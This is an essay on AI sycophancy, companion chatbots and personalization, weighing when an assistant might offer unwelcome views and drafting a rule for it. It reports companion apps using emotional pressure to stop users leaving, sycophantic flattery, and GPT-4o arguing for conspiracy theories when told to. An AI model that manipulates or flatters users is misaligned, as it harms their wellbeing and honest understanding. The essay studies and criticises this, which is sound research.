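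In one study, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. It was zero on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

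They then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six scripted answers, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's answer | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| It wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 |
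| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| It says it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five kinds of pressure worked, but not because people enjoyed them. Curiosity made people stay to hear one more thing, and anger prompted some of the other messages. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." De Freitas argues in his review that simulated distress makes users want to look after the companion. If so, pressure should work better on people already attached to their companion, but nobody has tested this yet.

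The experiment measured extra seconds in one session, so it can't show that these replies keep people on an app for months. They might drive users away, since the same tactics made people more inclined to quit in a further experiment. The audit also can't show that a company planned the replies. A model playing a possessive lover may produce clingy replies because such characters are clingy in fiction. But companies that earn money from subscriptions and advertising have little reason to correct this behavior.

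### Whether tastes or beliefs narrow

These studies measured loneliness, well-being, time with people and where people turn for advice, but none measured whether anyone's tastes or beliefs narrowed. Zhang and colleagues did ask how many chatbots each person felt comfortable discussing private matters with, but that number doesn't show variety, since nine chatbots may all have the same agreeable character. Ibrahim and colleagues measured willingness to be wrong, which reflects how firmly people hold their opinions, not which opinions they hold or how varied their sources are.

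Chat logs could fill this gap, but the companies hold them. Hwang and colleagues say that few studies have examined users of popular companion apps, partly because access to the apps' data is limited. Zhang and colleagues relied largely on what people reported about themselves.

With a user's consent, a researcher could label a year of her role-plays for setting, plot and who turns out to be right, as with Ines's mysteries. If the app also stored the replies she rejected, the researcher could compare what the model offered with what she kept, which a news summary doesn't allow. Suppose the model wrote 1,000 replies for Marta in the first month, 300 of which disagreed with Ines, and Ines kept 700, 70 of which disagreed with her. Her own selection would have reduced the share of disagreement from 30% to 10%. If only 12% of the replies on offer disagreed with her a year later, the model's replies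 would have narrowed before she chose among them. To find out whether her earlier choices had caused this, the researcher could give the model Marta's original description and the same new messages, without the year of conversation Ines had kept.

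## Deciding when an assistant should offer an unwelcome view

Ines wants to move to a larger flat across town and asks her assistant to write her landlord a letter giving notice. She assumes the rent cap will keep her next rent close to what she pays now. But owners in her city can set a new rent when a tenant moves out, so the larger flat may cost far more than she expects. She hasn't asked about this and won't enjoy hearing it.

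If the assistant tells her, it offers an unwelcome view. This is an accurate fact or serious argument that is relevant to what the user is doing but that she didn't ask for and is likely to dislike. False claims and lectures on subjects she hasn't raised don't count. Most people would probably want the assistant to mention the rent. They would disagree more about the economist's warning in her news summary, her sister's side of the quarrel, and how often the landlords turn out to be murderers.

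### Reasons to offer it

The simplest reason is that Ines probably wants to know. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. If Ines wants to be well informed, an assistant that leaves out displeasing facts satisfies a passing wish and frustrates one she cares about more. This argument doesn't impose anyone else's values on her, but it works only if she does care more about being well informed.

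The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a different reason in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that people reject may be true, or contain part of the truth that their own opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it end up holding their own view as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. Ines may be right about rent caps, but if she has never heard the argument about building, she doesn't know how well her view stands up to it.

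Mill was arguing against silencing people, though, and the builders can publish their case whether or not Ines's assistant mentions it. His argument gives her a good reason to listen, but it doesn't oblige a company to interrupt her. He also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, not just from their own teachers. An assistant that has agreed with Ines for two years is much like one of those teachers, so a link to the builders' own statement would come closer to what Mill wanted than the assistant's paraphrase.

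Other people also have a stake in what Ines knows. She and her landlord both vote, and both have to live with the result. They can argue usefully about the cap if both know what it covers and what the city expects it to do, but in the test with opposite profiles, each of their summaries left out three facts that the other's contained. Her satisfaction with her summary doesn't show whether it prepared her for that argument. This reasoning supports giving people common facts about public questions, but it doesn't apply to her taste in detective stories.

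### What people pick and what they endorse

The argument from Ines's own wishes depends on the difference between what a person picks when the options are in front of her (a momentary preference) and what she would endorse after thinking about the consequences (a reflective preference).

In Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, 54.6% of participants chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, from "accuracy first" to extreme flattery. In an automated test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. In tests with people, 200 participants discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and another 198 got help with their emails. These participants rated the accuracy-first version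 less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They may have disliked its manner more than its accuracy, but a developer who relied on these ratings would still drop the most accurate version.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could assume the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host moved it out of reach.

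In their mathematical model, a user reads a stream of items. After each one there is a chance q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But there is also a chance p that an item is so tempting that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. If an item she wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W, then on average:

items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

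net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each line, the first part covers the items she wants and the second covers those she reads after she has had enough. With invented values of v = 2 and W = 1, two changes to a service look identical in its usage records:

| | Chance she still wants more (q) | Chance she carries on without deciding (p) | Items read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
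| Before the change | 9 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Items become more worthwhile | 19 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 21 | 19 |
| Items become harder to put down | 9 in 10 | 11 in 12 | 21 | −1 |

Reading nearly doubles in both cases, but the user's benefit doubles in one and disappears in the other. A well-meaning company could therefore harm its users if it judged by reading time alone. A user who foresees the loss will stay away, which may be why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

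An obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Users valued the political tweets the algorithm picked 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's own tests showed that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer.

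The researchers then reordered each person's tweets by these answers. The new feed was less angry and hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This is some evidence against the argument that assistants should offer unwelcome views because users want them deep down. It isn't conclusive, because each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and few of those may have been civil posts from opponents. The users' quick answers about tweets may also differ from their considered judgements.

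Broad questions are even less useful. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and then rated 29,347 AI responses. People tended to reward models that others saw as strong on the qualities they cared about. But their priorities didn't predict whether they would reward the measurable text features that the researchers had matched to those qualities. Specific requests were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. If the same holds for viewpoints, a designer would learn little about Ines from a ticked box beside "I value diverse perspectives" and much more from a request like "Tell me when a policy I support could cost me money."

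A researcher needs the same person's judgement at two times to find out which kind of preference an assistant serves. The assistant could add a fact Ines is likely to dislike to a random half of her summaries, and she would rate every summary as she reads it. A week later, she would see both versions of each summary side by side and say which she would rather have received. If she had given higher ratings to the summaries without the added facts but now chose the versions with them, an assistant trained on her first ratings would be serving her immediate reactions. If she still preferred the versions without them, her preferences on reflection would not justify including the facts.

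*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to think about trade-offs. But a prompt can also steer people's answers. For example, "Would you rather have known the truth?" pushes people to say yes because no other answer seems respectable.

### Whether hearing the other side works

Even a user who wants to hear opposing views might gain nothing from them, or react against them. In a well-known experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018), Twitter users spent a month following a bot that shared opposing political views. According to *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), Republicans became substantially more conservative, while the shift among Democrats was not statistically significant. The same paper notes that exposure to opposing views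 has also reduced affective polarization, so it does not always backfire. The form of contact may matter. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment on wealth redistribution in which longer discussions narrowed the gap between people's opinions but short texts did not.

More news doesn't necessarily change minds either. For *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for four weeks, and analysed the 1,188 who used the site enough. For two of those weeks, one group's extension played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube would classify the user as interested in news. A second group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a third saw no change.

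In the first group, news rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos people watched, and was still at 8.7% in the week after the extension stopped. Their recommendations and viewing also became less one-sided, especially for conservatives. The banners had no detectable effect. People in the first group used YouTube no less than the others, but a survey found no change in their political participation, polarization or ability to tell true claims from false ones. Mill wanted people to understand their opinions, not necessarily to change them, so the polarization result wouldn't trouble him. The lack of improvement in accuracy is more disappointing, although two weeks of extra news may be too little to make a difference.

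Correcting one specific belief has a much better record. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers repeated the conversations with 2,193 people in two new experiments to find out why they work. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model that offered evidence against it.

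In the second experiment, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who had talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. About 23% of those who had thought the theory more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false. In the first experiment, confidence fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, compared with 10.9 points for the standard conversation.

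Three of the variations are encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to correct people briefly and openly. Halving the length of the replies didn't detectably weaken the effect, and neither did telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. A single message written for the person achieved about 79% of what a full conversation did. But the first experiment could detect only differences of roughly half the effect or more, so openness and brevity may still weaken it somewhat. The results also concern theories that plenty of evidence contradicts. Nobody could refute Ines's support for rent control in the same way, because it rests partly on what she thinks a city owes its tenants.

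On contested questions, who expresses a view may matter as much as the view itself. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. Affective polarization averaged 47.5 points at the start. Compared with people whose chatbot was an ally who agreed, it was 5.3 points lower among those who met an opponent who agreed and 3.1 points lower among those who met an ally who disagreed. Participants' own positions didn't change, nearly all the effects had gone a month later, and people found these conversations less satisfying.

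An honest assistant can't pretend to be a Republican, but it could tell Ines about a tenants' group that opposes the cap, or a landlord who supports it. That might surprise her in the same way, though the experiment didn't test it.

### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is paternalism. Ines is an adult, and nobody gave her assistant the job of improving her. Mill, a fierce opponent of paternalism, held that a person's own good never justifies forcing her to do something, but does justify reasoning with her or trying to persuade her. A sentence she can skip doesn't force her to do anything. This reply is weaker when the assistant repeats the sentence every evening, and it fails when the company changes what she sees without telling her. In the YouTube experiment, the intervention that worked ran in a hidden tab, and the visible one had no effect. The participants had agreed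 to take part in a study, but ordinary users of a product would not have. A company that wants results will be tempted to use the hidden method, so it matters that the openly persuasive conversations about conspiracy theories also worked.

A second worry is that if one company's assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people, a few employees decide which of those people's beliefs need a challenge. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can shift beliefs in either direction. In a series of experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when told to argue against it. Participants rated the model as more collaborative and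 its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory, so users may not notice when a company abuses its position.

The best reply is that companies keep this power even when their assistants don't offer unwelcome views. An assistant that summarizes an article has to leave most of it out, and the company's training and instructions already influence what it omits. This power can also be limited. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A rule about accuracy isn't enough, though, because GPT-4o kept some of its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Outsiders also need to see how a company decides what its assistant should challenge, which is one reason for companies to publish their rules,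 as some already do.

Another danger is false balance. If an assistant answered every opinion with its opposite, someone who correctly believed that vaccines are safe would keep hearing that they aren't, and might conclude that experts disagree. The definition of an unwelcome view excludes most such cases because it requires an accurate fact or a serious argument. An assistant can also say how strong the evidence is, for example by explaining that the forecast of 400 fewer flats comes from the city's economist and that a tenants' group disputes it. But someone still has to decide which arguments are serious, which raises the worry about power again.

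Finally, people have a right to be left alone with their entertainment. When Ines asks for a murder mystery set in a harbour town after a twelve-hour shift, she doesn't want a paragraph on the economics of letting flats. A year of stories about murderous landlords might affect how she sees real ones, but a fact about housing policy would spoil the story without doing much to inform her. The assistant could vary the culprits instead. For fiction, the right to be left alone outweighs the arguments for offering unwelcome views.

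### A limit on personalization, and the case against it

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* defends fitting models to individuals and still wants a limit. It argues that people form and revise their values partly through friction, and that a system which satisfies their current preferences too well may remove the occasions for doing so. Its proposal is for a system to satisfy the user as far as it can while keeping the diversity of viewpoints above a minimum. If S is the user's satisfaction with an output y, D its diversity and d the minimum, this means:

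maximize S(y), subject to D(y) ≥ d

The paper adds that many users have preferences about their preferences, such as not wanting to end up in a filter bubble, and that a system can learn these too. But this weakens the case for a fixed minimum, because a system that had learned that a user wants variety would provide it anyway. The minimum makes a difference only for people who don't want variety even on reflection, and they are the ones who could fairly call it paternalistic. Justifying it for them requires an argument that doesn't depend on the user's wishes, such as the one about shared facts. Defenders of the minimum also have to choose d and decide what D should count.

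Opponents of such limits can argue that recommenders benefit people simply by giving them what they want. Yu and colleagues describe this view and compare it to serving ice cream for breakfast and cake for dinner because people ask for them. That comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks adults may choose their own food. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that critics consider it elitist for social scientists to prescribe what news people should consume.

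An opponent could also argue that the problem is smaller than it looks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without advice from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their leanings, reducing the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

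The likely explanation is that the chatbot mentioned things people hadn't considered, even though it favoured their side. It made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A version instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chat. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to an approving chatbot, but they compared it with a disapproving one. Naveed and Fain's findings fit both results, as their participants gave lower ratings to the version that agreed less than usual, but didn't give higher ratings to those that agreed more.

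This is good evidence that conversations with an agreeable assistant don't always make people more extreme, but it is weaker evidence about Ines. The participants made one-off decisions that someone had just explained to them, whereas she has held her views on rent for years and her assistant has a detailed record of them. The results also give some support for offering unwelcome views, because the chatbot seems to have helped by raising points that people had missed.

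### Five cases

The arguments give different answers depending on what Ines is doing.

| Case | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A factual error that affects a choice | Ines gives notice because she thinks the cap will cover her next flat | Tell her before it writes the letter |
| A contested political question | She asks for a summary of the vote | Include the main facts that each side would dislike, and offer the opposing arguments without pressing them |
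| A matter of taste | She asks for another harbour mystery | Write it, and occasionally suggest something different |
| A requested fantasy | She wants the landlord to be the murderer | Write it without a correction |
| A lonely user | She tells her companion Marta that nobody else understands her | Comfort her, and gently leave room for other people's points of view |

All the arguments support correcting the factual error. Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Warning him doesn't restrict his freedom, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Likewise, Ines doesn't want a rent she can't afford, and she can still choose to move once she knows about it. The conspiracy experiments also suggest that a short, specific correction has a good chance of working.

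The arguments also lead to much the same conclusion about taste and fantasy, where the assistant should hold back. Variety may be good for Ines, but she can judge that for herself if the assistant sometimes offers her a mystery set in the mountains. This changes if she starts to treat a story as evidence. If she asks whether landlords really do kill tenants who complain, for example, the assistant should give her a factual answer.

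These considerations can conflict when the subject is political. If Ines thinks it over and still asks never to see the landlords' case, her reflective preference counts against including it, but the argument from shared facts doesn't depend on her consent. One compromise is to let her switch off the arguments but not the main facts. Without the forecast of fewer flats, she would misunderstand what the council had voted for, and the summary would be a poor one whatever her politics. A strict defender of user choice would reject even this compromise. The experiments can't settle that dispute, because it is about whether her neighbours have any claim on what she reads.

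Lonely users are the hardest case, because an assistant could do them serious harm either by speaking up or by staying silent. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice on health and relationships, found that some disliked the constant agreement, which one called "pandering". Others valued it, often because they had no comparable support from people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar split among ChatGPT users. Some warned that constant validation can make people feel justified in cutting off friends and relatives, while others said it had helped them. These are users' own accounts, so they can't show which effect is more common.

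Such a person might lose her only support if the assistant challenges her bluntly, but constant approval might make it harder for her to find any other. Marta could accept that Ines is hurt without accepting that her sister meant to hurt her, and then ask what her sister might say about that evening. This approach is closer to the neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments than to the challenging one. How soon and how often Marta should ask probably depends on how Ines is doing that night, which a chatbot may misjudge. If Ines seems to be in danger, her safety matters more than whose side Marta is on.

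## Writing the rule for the assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they train their models to follow. These rules cover much of what Ines's assistant would need, but they leave her hardest cases to the model's judgement, so a designer who wants predictable behaviour has to add more rules.

### What the published rules cover

The current version of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't infer such a request from what they think people want to hear. Ines can ask for the tenants' case and get it, but if she only asks for the news, her support for rent control is no reason for the model to take the tenants' side.

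The October version also has a new section on memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't use remembered information just because it is available, or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have gotten a better answer without personalization, a standard that Ines's summary of the rent-cap vote would fail.

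*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance on unrequested advice. OpenAI says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" lets people down where they most need help, while one that "privately decides" what they really want risks paternalism. It wants the model to point out information or consequences the user may have overlooked, for example before she sends an angry email, and leave the decision to her.

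日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it immediately and flatly refusing both count as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on explaining reasons. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to volunteer information when it can reasonably conclude the user would want it.

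| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Left to the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Don't tell people what they seem to want to hear | Don't flatter, and don't try to maximize engagement | How much praise is too much |
| Balance | Objective unless someone asks for a perspective | Balanced information on contested questions, without volunteering opinions on divisive ones | Which facts are central |
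| User autonomy | Point out what the user may have missed, then let her decide | Voice concerns, but respect her choices | Which concerns are worth raising |
| Reliance | Encourage contact with other people and don't replace it | Accept reliance that the user would endorse on reflection | What this user would endorse |
| Fiction | Take a perspective when asked | Honesty rules apply to sincere claims, not to role-play or requested persuasive writing | When a story starts to work as evidence |

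OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody can override the highest-level rules in a conversation. Users can switch off "User" rules by explicitly asking, and "Guideline" rules stop applying whenever the context makes clear that they should. In the February 2025 version, the rules against sycophancy and for an objective point of view were User rules, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. If they still are, Ines could turn off the rule for an objective point of view by asking, but her profile alone would not be enough.

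OpenAI explains why it leaves so much to users in *our approach to the model spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This partly answers the worry that a few employees would decide which beliefs need a challenge, although the company still writes the defaults.

Published rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (2025) points to an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, as it did a year earlier in its *Model Spec* (2025). On the day of the Spec's latest revision, the company changed GPT-6 to reduce flattering language, mostly for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models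 Updates & Release Notes*. Anthropic has a similar problem. The programmer Willison quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The draft below is therefore an attempt to settle some of the difficult cases for Ines.

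### A draft rule

1. The rule applies when the user asks for news, an explanation or advice, or is about to act on a factual mistake. It doesn't apply to fiction, role-play or matters of taste.
2. The assistant includes an unwelcome view if leaving it out would give a misleading picture of the subject, or would lead the user into a choice she would probably regret. Her circumstances may affect this decision, but her opinions may not.
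3. The assistant gives the point in one or two sentences, with its source and the strength of the evidence.
4. When giving advice, the assistant raises each point once. It returns to a point only if new evidence appears or the stakes rise.
5. Facts go where they belong in the answer. Longer arguments go behind a labelled link or an offer to explain.
6. The user can ask for more, or switch off the opposing arguments for an evening or permanently. She can't switch off corrections to facts she is about to act on, or the main facts in a news summary. She can ask for one side's case, and the assistant labels it as that.

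A designer could reasonably choose differently at every step. The first part of the rule could be narrower, with the assistant giving an opposing view only when asked. This would be simple and respect the user's autonomy, but Ines can't ask about the rules for new tenancies if she doesn't know they exist. The first part could also be wider and cover fiction, but her right to be left alone with her stories is a reason against that.

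The second part gives up an efficient method. An assistant that used people's politics to guess what they hadn't heard could spare Ines's landlord the economist's warning, which he already knows. But it would have to infer those politics and would sometimes get them wrong, as both models did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The method would also give neighbours different facts about the same vote, which is the problem the rule is meant to solve. A fixed list of sensitive topics would be easier to audit, but it would miss Ines's letter to her landlord and could add warnings to a pub quiz about immigration.

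For the third part, Mill's argument supports a full opposing case from someone who believes it, but shorter replies worked about as well in the experiments on conspiracy theories. The draft therefore starts with a short version and offers the long one.

The fourth part restricts repetition, but repetition helps people who missed a point or were too tired to take it in. A quota, such as one opposing view in every ten answers, would be easy to check, but it would make the assistant look for something to dispute when there was nothing, and withhold valid objections once it had used up the quota.

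A separate box headed "Other views" would be easier to find, skip and count than the inline facts of the fifth part, but someone who always skips the box would misunderstand the vote. Keeping the facts in the text and putting the arguments behind a link lets her skip the arguments and still understand the vote.

The sixth part has to cover memory. If Ines says "no more about landlords tonight" after a twelve-hour shift, the assistant should apply that request only until morning. If she said last month, "Never give me the landlords' arguments again," and now asks for the letter giving notice, the assistant should mention in one sentence that her next rent could be much higher, and then write the letter. That fact would help her, and it isn't an argument for landlords. Leaving it out would follow her instruction more literally, but she probably didn't have this situation in mind when she gave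 it.

### Informing and persuading

An assistant informs Ines when it gives her a relevant fact or argument and lets her weigh it. It persuades her when it chooses and arranges material to lead her to a particular conclusion. Under the draft rule, the assistant may inform her without being asked, but it may persuade her only if she requests it, for example by asking it to try to talk her out of moving.

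An assistant that informs rather than persuades gives the same main facts to people with opposite views, doesn't tailor its arguments to its user's personality, and stops once she has understood the point, even if she hasn't changed her mind. These signs are more useful to a designer than tone, because an assistant can sound neutral and still persuade. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that one-sided facts can persuade without any flattery.

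The distinction is less clear for factual errors. If Ines wrongly believes the cap covers new tenancies, the assistant should try to change that belief. It can still do this openly by quoting the council's text, and it can leave the choice about moving to her.

### A floor and a bonus

A system that scores several drafts needs the rule in a form it can calculate. The position paper's formula, which maximizes satisfaction S(y) while keeping diversity D(y) at or above d, needs only a second floor, a, for accuracy A(y):

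maximize S(y), subject to A(y) ≥ a and D(y) ≥ d

In plain terms, the system discards drafts that are inaccurate or too one-sided, and gives the user whichever of the rest she would like best. A common alternative is to add a bonus for diversity, with a weight w:

maximize S(y) + w × D(y)

The difference appears when the system gets better at pleasing its user. The article on the rent cap has three facts that tenants would dislike and three that landlords would dislike. D is the share of facts a summary includes from whichever group it covers less fully, so D doesn't depend on who is reading. The enjoyment scores below are invented, and w is 3.

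| Summary | D | Enjoyment at first | Total with bonus | Enjoyment after a year | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out everything tenants dislike | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 | **9.8** |
| Includes two facts from each group | 0.67 | 7.5 | **9.5** | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Includes all six | 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

At first the bonus works, and Ines gets the second summary. After a year the assistant has learned exactly how she likes to read about tenants, so the one-sided version scores 9.8 and wins. Between these two summaries, the bonus can offset an enjoyment gap of at most 3 × 0.67 = 2 points. The bonus is therefore most likely to fail for people with strong opinions and accurate profiles. With a floor of two thirds, Ines gets the second summary both times.

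The bonus has one advantage over a floor, which is that it lets the assistant choose a better but less diverse draft when every draft above the floor is terrible. A floor on viewpoints also risks false balance, unless the designer waives it when one side has no accurate facts or serious arguments. A floor on accuracy needs no such exception, because an assistant that can't write an accurate summary can say so.

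The diversity minimum also doesn't have to apply to every item. Ines can read ten harbour mysteries in a row without any one of them being too narrow. For fiction, the draft doesn't require the stories themselves to be diverse, but it sets a minimum number of suggestions for something different, such as two a month.

### How to offer something new

An assistant can mix in new material silently, label it, or ask the user first. Silent mixing takes no effort from her and can work, as the hidden tab in Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment showed. But she can't object to a change she doesn't know about, and if she finds out, she may stop trusting the rest. A label such as "outside your usual topics" is honest but makes the item easy to skip. Asking first gives her the most control but interrupts her the most.

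Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested a way of both asking users what they want and mixing different posts into their feed. It is meant for people who are bored with their feed but can't name what they want instead. After about 20 posts, a button appears. If the user taps it, she gets an AI-generated summary of her recent browsing, for example that 75% of the posts were food and fashion and that she tends to pause on travel posts. She then gets three or four choices, such as more travel or a complete surprise, and at most one further question. The system then replaces 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh and notifies her of the change.

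The researchers tested the design on 28 people aged 19 to 34, using 320 real posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu in 14 categories. Each feed began with about 80% of its posts in two or three of those categories. Everyone spent 15 minutes with a plain feed and 15 with a feed plus a search box. For a third session, half got the new design and half got a chat panel that displayed "How can I help you?" and waited for input.

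| | Feed only | Feed and search | User starts the chat | AI starts the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories browsed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Rise in entropy (bits) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 1.24 |
| Seconds until the first unfamiliar kind of post | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |
| Pleasant surprise (1 to 7) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

A rise of 1.24 bits multiplies the effective number of categories by about 2.4, compared with 1.3 for the waiting chat panel. People also found that the new design took less effort. Half of them typed nothing, while the median in the other group was 73 characters. Only 7 of the 14 people with the waiting panel opened it in the first five minutes, and four of the seven who didn't later said they hadn't known what to say.

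The two groups gave similar ratings of how much control they had, averaging 5.1 and 4.9 out of 7. Xie and Qi take this to mean that speaking first didn't make people feel less in control. But with only 14 people in each group, a difference would have to be very large, about 1.1 standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The design also combined speaking first with a description of the user's feed, ready-made choices and a follow-up question, so the result doesn't show which of these helped. A four-button panel that waited for the user might have worked as well. The researchers had deliberately made the feeds narrow and told people they could change them. Fifteen minutes is also too short to show whether anyone would tire of the question.

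In an earlier round of interviews, 9 of 12 people preferred an AI that commented after several minutes of browsing over one that waited to be asked or one that commented after every refresh. One said constant comments would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder". They wanted more suggestions when idle and fewer when concentrating, for example while comparing products.

For Ines's fiction, an occasional question seems best, such as "Your last twelve mysteries were set in harbours. Would you like one in the mountains?" Questions work less well for news. People can't sensibly answer "Would you like to know what this summary leaves out?" without knowing what that is, and those who are happy with their summary will tend to decline. The assistant should therefore put the main facts directly in the summary, and it can add a labelled link to the arguments.

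### Four requests

The first request is for a morning briefing. Under the draft rule, Ines would read: "The council voted seven to six to limit rent increases to 3% a year from January. Rents have risen twice as fast as wages since 2021, but the city's economist expects the cap to mean 400 fewer new flats over five years. Owners can still set a new rent when a tenant moves out, and will face fines if they overcharge." Her landlord's summary would have the same facts, but it might explain the fines in more detail, because they apply to him, while hers might explain what happens when she moves. A link below the summary leads to each side's arguments. This version includes two facts that each side would dislike, so it meets the floor of two thirds.

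Next, she asks for a thriller in which a property company bribes the council and has a tenant killed. The assistant writes it with a thoroughly wicked landlord and adds no note about responsible landlords. The rule applies only if she asks about the real world, for instance whether companies in her city have bribed councillors. The assistant then answers factually, and if it found no evidence of bribery, it says so.

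The quarrel is harder. Suppose Ines writes that she told her sister not to come at Christmas, after her sister missed her birthday dinner because of a late shift, and asks whether she was right. The late shift is a reason not to simply agree with her. A reply under the rule could be: "It makes sense that you were hurt. From what you've told me, though, she missed the dinner because of work, so cancelling Christmas may have seemed out of proportion to her. Do you know whether she tried to swap the shift?" The assistant makes the point once, doesn't invent a motive for the sister, and helps with whatever Ines decides to do next. If Ines only wanted to complain, sympathy would be enough, unless she was about to act on a mistake.

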